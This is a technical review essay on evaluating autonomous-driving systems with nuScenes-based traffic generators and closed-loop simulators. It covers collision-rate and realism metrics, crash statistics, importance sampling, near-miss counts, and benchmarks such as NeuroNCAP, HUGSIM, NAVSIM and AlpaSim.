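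Li, Lan and colleagues suggest that the collision objective can be unstable without the map penalty. The last rows for each generator partly support this, since adding the objective to the map penalty never lowers the rate. But instability alone would more likely produce erratic results, and the diffusion model's rate fell by 12 to 15 points at all five settings. The objective itself may be partly responsible, because it attracts controlled cars only to uncontrolled ones and so could separate controlled cars that would otherwise have hit each other. Nobody seems to have tested this.

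A high collision rate isn't evidence of control if the rate is just as high without the guidance. A more direct measure would be how much the rate changes when the model is asked for collisions. With the map penalty on throughout, adding the collision objective raised RiskFlow's rate by one or two scenes in 100 and the diffusion model's by zero to five. RiskFlow and CCDiff have the same controllability score with five vehicles, and most of that score comes from collisions that happened anyway.

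RiskFlow could be an improvement even if its collision rate is no higher than that of a generator without guidance. Such a generator may crash because it drives badly, and the unguided diffusion model also spent 4.25% of its time off the road. Replacing those crashes with an equal number of plausible ones on the road would be real progress. The ablation partly supports this argument, because the off-road rate falls sharply, but it doesn't show which collisions happened on the road or which involved a car that the tester was steering.

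Counting only crashes that involve the tested driver excludes many of the crashes that happen even when the generator isn't trying to cause one. In an ablation by Guo and colleagues, the tested driver crashed in 3.6% of runs when guidance only kept the traffic feasible, and in 51.4% when the generator also tried to cause a crash. Even with a small number of runs, this difference is far better evidence that the generator can control the outcome than a gain of one or two scenes.

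CTG and CCDiff also compare very differently under the two definitions. Their scene-level collision rates with five controlled vehicles are almost the same, at 42% and 46%, but Guo and colleagues report that the tested driver crashed in 1.2% of runs with CTG and 39.9% with CCDiff. The experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that few of CTG's collisions involve the tested driver.

*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) argues that the collision rate should generally stay low even in dangerous traffic, partly because its training data contain no collisions. Its goal is scenes with a short time to collision but no contact. Because dull traffic also has a low collision rate, the paper reports both that rate and the shortest time to collision between the ego vehicle and the nearest vehicle ahead, capped at 10 seconds.

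*SaFeR* (2026) counts collisions as successes but also checks whether the ego vehicle could have avoided them. In the paper's comparison, ADV-BMT had the highest collision rate, but most of its crashes were unavoidable even in theory. Testers can't use those crashes to tell a good driving system from a bad one, yet each would raise a controllability score.

### Should dangerous traffic stay close to the log?

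Distance from the log is an odd measure of realism for a generator designed to change what happened. Suppose a car waited at a junction in the recording, but the generator makes it pull out at 2 m/s² for 3 seconds and then brake hard. The car ends up more than 9 metres from its recorded position, although drivers make this mistake every day. Another car could jerk from side to side along its recorded path, as no driver would, and still have an FDE of zero by ending at its recorded position. Xu and colleagues reject displacement as a measure of realism even for ordinary traffic.

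The case for keeping displacement as a measure is that the log is the only direct evidence of what these drivers did on this street. A small change to a recorded scene is more likely to be believable than a large one. If two generators produce equally useful near misses, but one has to move every car 13 metres and the other only 5, the second has probably disturbed the scene less. Displacement is also a fair test for bystanders, who have no reason to change their behaviour unless the attack affects them.

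The measure would be more useful if researchers reported it separately for attackers and bystanders. Another option for ordinary traffic is TrafficSim's evaluation, which samples 15 futures from each starting scene and records the distance between the log and the closest sample. A model can then generate varied futures and still score well, as long as one of them is close to what happened. This wouldn't help much with guided traffic, because guidance pushes all 15 samples towards a crash.

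Comparing distributions of acceleration and jerk doesn't require simulated vehicles to follow the log, but averaging over all vehicles and time steps can obscure a crash. Five vehicles simulated for 10 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second produce 500 acceleration values. If an attacker accelerates at an implausible 8 m/s² for half a second, only five of those values change, and the Wasserstein distance moves by at most about 0.08 m/s². In the earlier example, slightly rough driving by every vehicle gave a distance of 0.3 m/s².

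Guo and colleagues' realism score compares simulated and real motion in this way, with no term for distance from the log. When they removed the guidance that keeps traffic feasible and left only the attack, the average impact speed rose about eightfold, from 2.1 to 17.0 m/s, and off-road runs rose from 0.1% to 1.4%. The realism score fell only from 0.75 to 0.73, so that score alone gives little sign that the crashes became much faster.

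A comparison with real crashes would be more relevant than one with ordinary driving. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which starts from nuScenes scenes and has produced over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. CrashSim takes its mix of crash types from statistics published by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. The paper judges realism partly by how each collision develops and whether the drivers' behaviour is plausible. A realistic mix of crash types is weak evidence, because the collection was built from those statistics. The way a collision develops is harder to match by design, and checking it covers the few seconds that have little effect on average displacement and acceleration.

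## How much can five and a half hours of driving say about rare danger?

At the average speed of 16 km/h that Caesar and colleagues report, 5.5 hours of driving covers 88 kilometres, or about 55 miles. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), American drivers had 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles in 2024, or one for every 533,000 miles.

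Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so a given car is in one more often than that. NSC, the US National Safety Council, summarises NHTSA figures that put 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, or one for every 484,000 kilometres driven. The expected number of crashes for the nuScenes recording cars is therefore

88 / 484,000 = 0.00018

Someone would have to record about 5,500 datasets of this size to expect one crash. The chance that a single dataset would include a fatal crash is a little under one in a million.

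The true figure for nuScenes is probably higher, because busy city junctions are likely to have more crashes per kilometre than the average American road, and many minor crashes are never reported to the police. NSC's own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is 23.3 million vehicles. Even with that estimate, and with nuScenes streets five times as dangerous as average, the expected number of crashes would be only about 0.002.

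Driving 88 kilometres without a crash proves very little about a driver's safety. If a driver crashes at a constant rate of r per kilometre, the chance of no crash over that distance is e^(−88r). This falls to 5% when r = 3/88, or one crash every 29 kilometres. At 95% confidence, a crash-free record rules out only drivers who crash more often than that. This limit is about 16,000 times the American crash rate, and at nuScenes speeds it means a crash every two hours. Waymo had the same problem even with its own cars' far longer record. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that zero or low counts of severe collisions "only provide performance bounds", so the company also relies on simulation and staged tests.

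### Other vehicles and chosen scenes

The other vehicles in the scenes add exposure. A keyframe has 20 of them on average, and moving cars average 6.6 m/s. If all 20 moved all the time, they would add 20 × 6.6 m/s × 20,000 s, or 2,640 kilometres. The expected number of vehicles in a crash would rise to 0.006, and seeing no crashes still wouldn't rule out a rate of one every 900 kilometres, over 500 times the American rate. But many of these vehicles are parked, and a light bump between two of them would be hard to tell from the false collisions that inexact boxes produce.

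The bias from hand-picking scenes is harder to correct for. Suppose 100 scenes contain a jaywalker, which would be 18 an hour. The team cut the scenes from 15 hours of driving. If they kept every jaywalker, the rate over those 15 hours was under 7 an hour. But they had already picked those hours from a larger collection, so the rate in ordinary driving could be even lower, and nobody outside the company can calculate it. For crashes, the bias could go either way, because a crash would have made an interesting scene but a company might not want to publish one.

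The choice of scenes can greatly affect how often a driver collides. In *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a cautious rule-based driver among traffic replayed from drone recordings of Chinese junctions. The driver collided in 3.0% of unselected scenes and in 30.3% of scenes selected for a low time to collision.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a small dataset is more likely to contain some. Li, Fu and colleagues counted them in several datasets. They call an encounter critical if the time to collision falls below 3 seconds, or if one road user reaches the point where their paths cross less than 3 seconds after the other has left it. They exclude ordinary car-following, stationary vehicles and cars driving side by side.

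| Dataset | Critical encounters | Per hour | Hours implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,486 | 313 | 4.7 |
| nuPlan | about 43,000 | 101 | 425 |
| Waymo Open Motion | about 145,000 | 1,320 | 110 |
| Argoverse 2 | about 115,000 | 1,506 | 76 |
| SinD 2.0 | 32,682 | 1,453 | 22.5 |

The last column divides the count by the hourly rate to give the implied hours of driving. For nuScenes, this matches the length of the 850 scenes with public labels. The paper lists nuScenes as 320 hours long, which must be a mistake. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) gives that length for the first Argoverse dataset. For Waymo and Argoverse 2, the implied hours are far below the full length, so the counts probably cover only part of each dataset. At Waymo's hourly rate, its full 574 hours would contain about 500 times as many critical encounters as nuScenes.

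The hourly rates are less reliable than the difference in size. Li, Fu and colleagues call their figures for datasets recorded from vehicles approximate, and Waymo's overlapping windows may count some encounters twice. The rate in nuScenes is three times that in nuPlan, which the same company recorded partly in the same cities. Hand-picking scenes would produce such a difference, but the two datasets' labels also differ.

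A rate of 313 an hour means one critical encounter every 11.5 seconds, so most of these can't be near misses in the everyday sense. At one of the Chinese junctions, in Changchun, half the gaps drivers accepted when turning across traffic were 3.6 seconds or shorter. A count with a limit of 1 second would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one for nuScenes. There doesn't seem to be a published count of hard braking either, and it would be unreliable because the labels are half a second apart.

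Two situations with the same low time to collision can also differ greatly in danger. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) proposes measuring the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. Suppose two cars are 2 seconds from contact. If their paths overlap by only 30 centimetres, a sideways acceleration of 0.15 m/s² is enough to avoid it. If one is directly in front of the other and both are 1.8 metres wide, swerving clear takes 0.9 m/s².

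Extreme value methods estimate crash rates from near misses by fitting a curve to the closest encounters and extending it to the point of contact. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) applies such a method to Argoverse 2 rather than nuScenes or Waymo because the makers of Argoverse 2 selected scenes with a lot of interaction. This provides more data for fitting the curve, but the estimated crash rate applies only to driving like that in the selected scenes.

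### What happens before and after

The dangerous part of an encounter usually fits into 20 seconds. *WaymoQA* (2025) reports that critical events in 22-second Waymo recordings often last about 2 to 4 seconds. Understanding how the danger arose requires more footage than the event itself. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) uses a Japanese collection of over 220,000 dashcam near misses. Each clip includes about 10 seconds before the critical moment and 5 seconds after.

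If a 20-second scene starts at a random time and overlaps an event lasting d seconds, the chance that it contains the whole event is

(20 − d) / (20 + d)

A 20-second scene placed at random would capture in full 74% of the 3-second events it overlapped, but only 14% of the 15-second ones. People chose the nuScenes scenes, so they presumably cut off fewer events than chance would. But simulators see less than the full scene, because they use the first second or more as history and often run for only 8 or 10 seconds. Some encounters wouldn't fit into any scene. At one junction in Chongqing, Li, Fu and colleagues found that a tenth of interactions lasted more than 21 seconds.

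A scene may leave out the cause of the danger. A driver who has waited a minute for a gap may accept a smaller one than a driver who has just arrived, but if both are stationary when the scene starts, their tracks look the same. Alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 30% of US road deaths in 2024, according to NHTSA, but the nuScenes boxes don't show whether a driver has been drinking.

A scene can also cut off the end of a dangerous event. If a car pulls out in the 19th second and the scene stops with another car approaching it at speed, the log doesn't show whether the approaching driver braked or swerved. A model can learn from this scene how the danger began, but not how the drivers got out of it.

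### From a possible crash to a probable one

A generated collision proves that some sequence of movements in the simulator makes the tested system crash. How often such a crash would happen on a real road depends on how often people make those movements. A generator that searches for crashes produces them more often than real traffic does, so its collision rate can't be used to estimate the real one.

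Importance sampling can correct for this. The tester draws N scenarios from a distribution q in which danger is common, and weights each one by how much rarer it is in normal traffic, p:

estimated crash probability = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if scenario xᵢ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car waiting at a side road pulls out in front of traffic 1% of the time. The tester makes it pull out half the time and runs 1,000 simulations. The tested system crashes in 40 of the 500 runs in which the car pulls out, and in none of the others. The raw crash rate is 4%, but each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is

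40 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0008

or 8 crashes in 10,000 encounters. The standard error is about 0.00012. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about 52,000 runs for the same precision, because the car would pull out in only 1% of them.

Researchers have used this method in driving tests for years. Li, Lan and colleagues describe how Zhao and colleagues applied it to cars cutting in from the next lane, and how Feng and colleagues selected test scenarios by both how often they occur and how difficult they are. Such methods generally represent a scenario with a few predefined variables, which makes p and q fairly easy to calculate.

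Doing the same with a traffic generator trained on nuScenes is much harder, first of all because p has to come from the data. If the training scenes contained 200 encounters like the one above, two cars would pull out on average, but there would be a 13% chance of none. A model trained on a sample with none could assign pulling out a probability near zero. If the true probability is 1% and the tester uses 0.1%, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low, and more simulations won't reveal the mistake.

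The weights also become extreme over a whole rollout. A 10-second run with a new plan every half-second has 20 plans. If guidance doubles the probability of each plan in one run, that run's weight is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Another run might have a weight thousands of times larger, so a few runs can determine the estimate.

Guo and colleagues come closer than most to having the numbers this would require. They steer a diffusion model by adding a control u to its random process, and can calculate how far the result departs from normal traffic:

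KL = average of ∫ ½ (u/g)² dt

where g is the strength of the random noise. KL is the average logarithm of the ratio q/p, so zero means no departure. Importance sampling needs the ratio for each run, not just the average. The formula also leaves out the rough paths that their program blends into the unfinished traffic. They don't convert their collision rates into real-world frequencies.

### Comparing generated crashes with real ones

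Even if nobody can calculate the probability of a generated crash, testers can check whether it resembles real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* compares its CrashSim scenarios with crashes reconstructed from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The paper divides each crash into four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, responding to the emergency, and colliding.

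In the real crashes, the emergency response took up 32% of the sequence, and drivers braked harder as the collision approached. In CrashSim, the emergency response took up 22%. Scenarios from STRIVE and LD-Scene had little emergency response, and their vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. This is a serious fault in a safety test because on a real road the other driver often brakes too, which gives the tested system more time and makes the impact slower.

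CrashSim achieves this partly by looking up a similar real crash and adapting its timing to the nuScenes scene. Without this step, the share fell to 12%, so the patterns its traffic model learned from ordinary driving were evidently a poor guide to how people behave just before a crash.

The paper also compares the mix of crash types with NHTSA statistics, using the total variation distance, the share of crashes that would have to change type for the two mixes to match. This distance was 0.093 for CrashSim and 0.281 without the vision-language model that chooses a likely conflict for each scene. Lane-change crashes were still too common because nuScenes has many scenes with cars in adjacent lanes. The choice of starting scenes therefore affects the mix of crashes even when real statistics guide the generator.

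Like the NHTSA statistics, the SHRP2 reconstructions appear to be used both to guide CrashSim and to evaluate it. A stronger test would withhold some real crashes from the generator or use a different data source. The Japanese near misses are one option, but someone would first have to reconstruct the vehicles' paths from dashcam video. Police records cover many more crashes but often miss minor ones, which naturalistic recordings may capture (Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano, *Refinements in Benchmarking for Vulnerable Road User Collisions*).

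Experts could also rate a mixture of real and generated near misses without knowing which were which. *WaymoQA* used human judgment in a similar way, selecting candidate scenes with 47 NHTSA crash types and then having annotators decide which were safety-critical. Raters would probably spot a car that accelerates for no reason, but they could hardly judge whether a plausible mistake happens once in a thousand journeys or once in a million.

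### Finding faults without knowing their frequency

Many people who generate dangerous scenarios would say they aren't trying to estimate a crash rate. Guo and colleagues distinguish falsification, which searches for violations of a safety requirement, from rare-event simulation. A software tester who finds an input that crashes a program reports the bug without estimating how many users will type it. Similarly, STRIVE's scenarios showed that a planner couldn't leave its lane, and engineers can act on that without knowing how often such scenarios occur.

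Dangerous scenes can also separate planners that perform similarly in ordinary ones. When the CrashSim paper compared five planners, the range of their normalised scores was 0.08 on ordinary nuScenes scenes and 0.58 on the generated dangerous ones.

I think this reply is right about finding faults, but frequency matters again once a repair has a cost.

 When Rempe and colleagues first retuned their planner on STRIVE's scenes, its crash rate fell by 17.2 percentage points in dangerous scenes and rose by 1.4 points in ordinary ones. If p is the share of dangerous scenes on the road, the change reduces crashes overall only if

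17.2 × p > 1.4 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 7.5%, or about one scene in 13. Scenes as dangerous as STRIVE's are surely much rarer than that, so the retuned planner would probably have crashed more often in normal use. (Their later version avoided this problem.)

A search that finds no faults is also hard to interpret, because the system may be safe or the generator may be bad at finding the system's weaknesses.

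### Two cities

Going by the share of keyframes, about 3 of the 5.5 hours come from Boston and 2.5 from Singapore. Drivers cross oncoming traffic when turning left in Boston and when turning right in Singapore. Researchers could mirror the Singapore scenes to get more examples of right-hand traffic, but those scenes would still reflect Singapore's driving habits and traffic rules. A model trained on both cities without mirroring has to infer which side to drive on from the map and the other vehicles. If it gets this wrong at a quiet junction, it may produce a head-on crash that doesn't reflect how people drive in either city.

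Two cities also cover little of the variation in how people drive. Li, Fu and colleagues measured the gaps drivers accepted when turning across traffic at six Chinese junctions. The median was 3.6 seconds in Changchun and 5.1 in Tianjin, and ranged from 5.0 to 7.55 seconds across three junctions in Chongqing. They suggest that the layout, the view and the available space affect the gap. An estimate of how often cars pull out, and any crash rate calculated from it, may therefore not apply even to another junction in the same city.

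Lin and colleagues warn that small changes in road structure or in other drivers' behaviour can make a traffic model much worse. Guo and colleagues and *CCFM* test nuScenes-trained generators on nuPlan, but this only partly checks for that problem. nuPlan adds Las Vegas and Pittsburgh but shares Boston and Singapore with nuScenes. A high collision rate on nuPlan also doesn't establish that the attackers drive like people in Las Vegas.

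## Can nuScenes scenes test a car that drives from camera images?

The simulators described so far give each driver the positions of nearby vehicles as numbers. If the tested car ends up a metre to the left of the recorded path, the program recalculates those positions. Camera images are harder to correct because nearby objects shift more than distant ones. When a camera moves one metre sideways, a parked car 5 metres ahead shifts by about 11 degrees in its view, and a building 50 metres away by about 1 degree. The move also reveals parts of the street that the parked car had hidden, and the recording may contain no picture of them.

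This is a problem for testing end-to-end driving systems, in which one network takes camera images and outputs the car's path. A closed-loop test needs new images from wherever the system has driven the car. For years, most researchers who used nuScenes to test these systems avoided the problem by testing in open loop.

### Planning without looking

In the usual nuScenes planning test, a system predicts the recording car's path over the next 3 seconds from the recorded images. The tester measures the predicted path's average distance from the human driver's path and checks whether the predicted path overlaps any other road user in the log. UniAD and VAD became the standard systems to compare against.

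In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network that used no cameras or lidar. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD. The command reveals part of the answer, because testers derive it from where the car actually went, but without it the error was still only 0.35 metres.

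The network collided slightly more often than VAD (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision count was also crude, because it used a grid of half-metre squares on which even the human driver's own path registered as a collision in about 2% of samples.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues also removed the past positions, since a human driver had produced them. Their network still had an average error of 0.35 metres. When they then gave VAD blank images, its perception failed completely, but its planned paths changed little. The paths became absurd when they set its speed input to 100 m/s.

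Their explanation is that the recording car drove straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. The nuScenes team had picked scenes with interesting traffic, but the recording car often had nothing difficult to do. The cameras did help keep planned paths on the road, which the usual scores didn't measure. Three seconds ahead, the blind network's path crossed the road's edge in 6.6% of cases, about twice UniAD's rate.

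Researchers kept using the open-loop test despite these criticisms. *ReAL-AD* (2025) still calls nuScenes a key benchmark, although it also reports closed-loop results from CARLA. The blind planner did much worse in closed-loop driving. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a version of it and ran it in rebuilt nuScenes scenes, where it completed 13% of its routes on average. It also had the best collision score of the nine systems compared, because it hardly moved.

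### Rebuilding a street from its recording

To make images for a closed-loop test, researchers first turn the recording into a three-dimensional model. One method, a neural radiance field (NeRF), trains a network to represent the colour and density of every point in the scene. A newer one, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as millions of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing direction.

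To calculate a pixel, the program sorts the blobs along the line of sight and blends them from front to back:

colour = Σ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has brightness 100 and opacity 0.6, and a solid one behind it has brightness 200, the pixel gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140. Training compares images computed this way with the recorded ones and adjusts the blobs until the images match. The program can then place the camera somewhere else and repeat the calculation.

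A scene model can match the recorded images and still have the wrong shape. A blob meant to be part of a lane marking can float above the road and look correct from the recorded path, but the marking then looks bent from the next lane. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) prevents much of this by forcing each patch of road to be nearly flat. On nuScenes scenes, this made images from the recorded path slightly worse and images from new viewpoints clearly better, so a tester who checks only the recorded viewpoints could choose the wrong method.

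Moving vehicles need separate models. A recording often shows only one or two sides of a car, so a model built from it looks wrong if the car later turns in front of the tested vehicle. Zhou and colleagues therefore insert cars from a collection of over 100 photographed from all sides. They add a soft shadow under each car, as if the sun were directly overhead.

Rendered images still degrade when the camera is far from the recorded path or very close to an object. Pedestrians blur because the method treats moving objects as rigid. Lin and colleagues compared the statistics of rendered and real images and judged the rendered ones realistic enough up to about 0.6 metres to the side of the recorded path. A full lane change moves the car farther than this limit and farther than the 2 or 3 metres that *AETHER* allowed.

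### NeuroNCAP: one car on a script

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) took the idea for their *NeuroNCAP* test from Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings. They chose 14 of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes and rebuilt them with a NeRF-based method. They then removed every moving road user and put one vehicle back, on a collision course with the tested car. If the tested car keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about 4 seconds.

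In the stationary scenarios, the inserted vehicle stands in the tested car's lane. In the frontal ones it drives towards the car in the same lane, and in the side ones it crosses the car's path. It follows a script and doesn't react. The team ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the inserted vehicle's position, direction and speed.

A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

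4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / impact speed with no reaction)

If doing nothing would lead to an impact at 15 m/s and the system reduces the impact speed to 6 m/s, the score is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, both trained on nuScenes. UniAD normally includes a correction step that pushes its planned path away from space it expects other road users to occupy. The team built a similar step for VAD and ran both systems with and without the correction. They also wrote a simple rule that brakes if a system detects anything in front of the car and less than 2 seconds away.

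| System | Average score | Collisions: stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD without correction | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD without correction | 0.66 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with correction | 2.75 | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |

The braking rule used UniAD's own detections from the same kind of images and avoided over 90% of the crashes into stationary cars. UniAD had therefore usually detected the car and planned a path through it anyway, so poor images don't explain most of these crashes. The rule's failure in the frontal scenarios is less informative, because braking alone can't prevent those crashes.

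On the unedited scenes, UniAD's error 3 seconds ahead was 1.16 metres with real images and 1.24 metres with rendered ones. The small difference is reassuring, but these scenes are the easiest to render.

The correction step adjusts each point of the path separately, which sometimes made UniAD steer into the other car and accelerate. A later system did better in the frontal scenarios, where *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a score of 2.38, compared with 1.44 for VAD with correction.

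The script is less of a weakness here than in a long simulation, since a driver who has drifted into the wrong lane may well not react within 4 seconds. I think removing the other traffic is a bigger weakness, because a system that swerves into the next lane gets full marks even if the original scene had a car there.

### HUGSIM: replay, rules and attackers

HUGSIM covers more than 70 sequences from nuScenes, Waymo, KITTI-360 and PandaSet. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) counts 436 scenarios in its test set, 199 of them in the two hardest groups. The other vehicles move differently in each group.

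Easy scenarios have mostly stationary or replayed vehicles. In medium scenarios, the tested car may meet a stopped vehicle, a slower one or one that brakes suddenly. Zhou and colleagues use the Intelligent Driver Model to control the moving vehicles in nuScenes scenes. In the other datasets, moving vehicles hold a constant speed, because only nuScenes came with both camera images and the detailed maps that the team's version of the model needs.

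Hard and extreme scenarios add attackers. The program generates many paths that an attacking car could physically drive and predicts the tested car's path from its current motion. It then looks for the path with the lowest cost:

cost = closest distance to the tested car + λ × number of other cars it would hit

The attacker chooses its path again as the scene develops, so it can follow a car that dodges. In extreme scenarios it replans more often and is more likely to take the most aggressive path. Unlike STRIVE, this method has no learned traffic model to favour humanlike paths. Its cost function also doesn't measure whether the tested car could escape.

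HUGSIM's score, the HD-Score, combines four measures at each moment and multiplies their average by the share of the route completed:

HD-Score = route completion × average of [no collision × on the road × (time-to-collision and comfort)]

The last bracket is a weighted average of two scores. Zhou and colleagues tested UniAD, VAD and LTF, a camera-based system trained on nuPlan. These are their results for the nuScenes scenes:

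| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles | stationary or replayed | rule-based | some attackers | more persistent attackers |
| UniAD | 0.589 | 0.378 | 0.365 | 0.168 |
| VAD | 0.348 | 0.132 | 0.204 | 0.158 |
| LTF | 0.616 | 0.307 | 0.226 | 0.171 |

LTF's score fell by half from the easy scenarios to the medium ones, neither of which includes an attacker. VAD scored better in the hard scenarios than in the medium ones. Evidently, a stopped or slow car ahead was often enough to make these systems fail. The groups differ in both the situation and the traffic model, so the table can't show how much of each drop comes from making the traffic reactive.

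### Training a planner on its own mistakes

Lin and colleagues used HUGSIM to improve UniAD, VAD and LTF without retraining them from scratch. They let each system drive in rebuilt nuScenes scenes and disturbed its planned paths by rotating them, shortening them and adding noise. They discarded runs that strayed too far from the recorded path because the images there would be poor. The remaining runs showed what happened after many small mistakes, which the original logs did not show.

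They trained two models on these runs to add to the planner. The first, a diffusion model, proposes corrections to the planner's path. The second estimates the results of each corrected path over the next 1.25 seconds, including progress, distance from the route, collisions and speeding. While driving, the combined system, called MPA, generates 20 candidate paths and follows the one with the best estimated results.

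The training data came from 290 scenes. Lin and colleagues tested MPA on 70 of the Singapore scenes used to generate that data and on 70 new scenes from Boston, all with replayed traffic. A third test used 10 safety-critical scenes, each with one or a few adversarial cars inserted. The scores below are HD-Scores out of 100.

| Planner | Boston, original | Boston, with MPA | Safety-critical, original | Safety-critical, with MPA |
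|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 22.2 | 60.9 | 4.5 | 70.4 |
| VAD | 29.3 | 61.2 | 16.0 | 74.7 |
| LTF | 41.9 | 57.0 | 24.2 | 56.3 |

Most of the gain comes from getting further along the route. In the safety-critical scenes, UniAD's route completion rose from 11% to 95%, while its no-collision score hardly changed (76.2 to 76.8). That score measures crashes poorly here, because imprecise shapes in the rebuilt scenes cause false collisions that usually don't end the run. Serious collisions do end the run, so completing 95% of the route means the car avoided most of them.

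UniAD and VAD, each combined with MPA, scored higher in the safety-critical scenes than in ordinary Boston traffic. Either the attackers were fairly easy to avoid or the ten scenes were easy in other ways. Ten scenes are also too few for precise averages. MPA was trained and tested in the same simulator, and its training rewards resemble parts of the HD-Score, so some of its improvement may not carry over to a real car.

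### NAVSIM and AlpaSim

NAVSIM avoids most of the rendering problem by having the driving system plan only once. The system receives real images from nuPlan and plans 4 seconds of driving. NAVSIM then moves the car along that path and scores safety, comfort and progress. *PlanWAM* (2026) reports that NAVSIM's standard test set has 12,146 scenes.

This corrects a fault of distance-based scores, which can rate driving off the road as better than slowing down in lane. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by one of the groups behind NAVSIM, compares two departures from a recorded drive at 100 km/h. Slowing to 70 km/h in the same lane puts the car an average of 18.75 metres from its recorded positions, while swerving 1.8 metres off the road puts it an average of 0.90 metres away. A simplified NAVSIM score, where higher is better, gives slowing down 0.70 and the swerve zero.

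In NAVSIM's first version, the other cars replay their recorded motion. In the second, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and the test adds rendered images from positions slightly off the recorded path. These images are rendered before the test, so what the planner sees next still isn't generated from its actions.

NAVSIM turned out to have a shortcut too. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the camera input of a strong planner, DrivoR, with stored information from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same place. The planner could therefore have information about the road layout, but not about the cars currently on it. It scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memory. It drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense, and the car's initial speed and acceleration often showed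 that the human driver was already braking. The result was similar on the second version, so making the traffic reactive did not remove the shortcut.

The AlpaSim challenge of 2026, which KE:SAI runs with Nvidia and the research group OpenDriveLab, tests systems in closed loop, so the simulator renders new images from the car's new position after each action. Systems must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a plan every tenth of a second. The organisers run them on thousands of private scenes from ten countries, and each team gets the same fixed number of official submissions. The challenge has two tracks, one based on nuPlan and the other on Nvidia's Physical AI AV dataset, which has 1,700 hours of driving.

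The traffic is less advanced than the images. On the Physical AI AV track, the other vehicles replay their logged movements, according to *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system that came third. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres sideways from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, with full marks for covering 80% of the recorded distance. Counting only collisions that are the tested car's fault should remove many of the false rear-end crashes that replay produces, but the score will still miss the dangers that replay hides.

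Gao and colleagues compared several planners on NAVSIM, on HUGSIM and on 433 AlpaSim scenes of their own choosing:

| Planner | NAVSIM, first version (0–100) | HUGSIM (0–1) | AlpaSim (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.322 | 0.349 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.461 | 0.331 |
| KE:SAI's open planner | 88.6 | 0.457 | 0.774 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.460 | 0.907 |

DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score of the four planners and the worst HUGSIM score. The last two planners trained in AlpaSim, and Gao and colleagues used these 433 scenes to develop Lao Siji, so both have an advantage in the final column. HUGSIM is the fairer closed-loop comparison, and three of the four planners have nearly the same score on it.

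Planners can rely on the car's own speed instead of the camera images, and this shortcut still affects how people train them. KE:SAI's planner gets the speed only after it has learned to interpret images, because a planner that has it from the start tends to maintain that speed and brake too late. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that the resulting planner drives competitively on six benchmarks using one set of weights.

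### What nuScenes still contributes

The camera tests above control traffic with replay, scripts, simple rules or a search for the nearest collision, and none uses a learned model like BITS. nuScenes is useful for going beyond replay because its maps cover the same scenes as its images. This allowed Zhou and colleagues to add rule-based traffic, which they could not do with the other three datasets in HUGSIM.

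Widely used systems such as UniAD and VAD were trained on images from the six nuScenes cameras. A researcher can therefore test them on nuScenes with their published weights and rule out an unfamiliar camera position as the cause of a failure. HUGSIM renders its images with the nuScenes camera layout even for scenes from other datasets.

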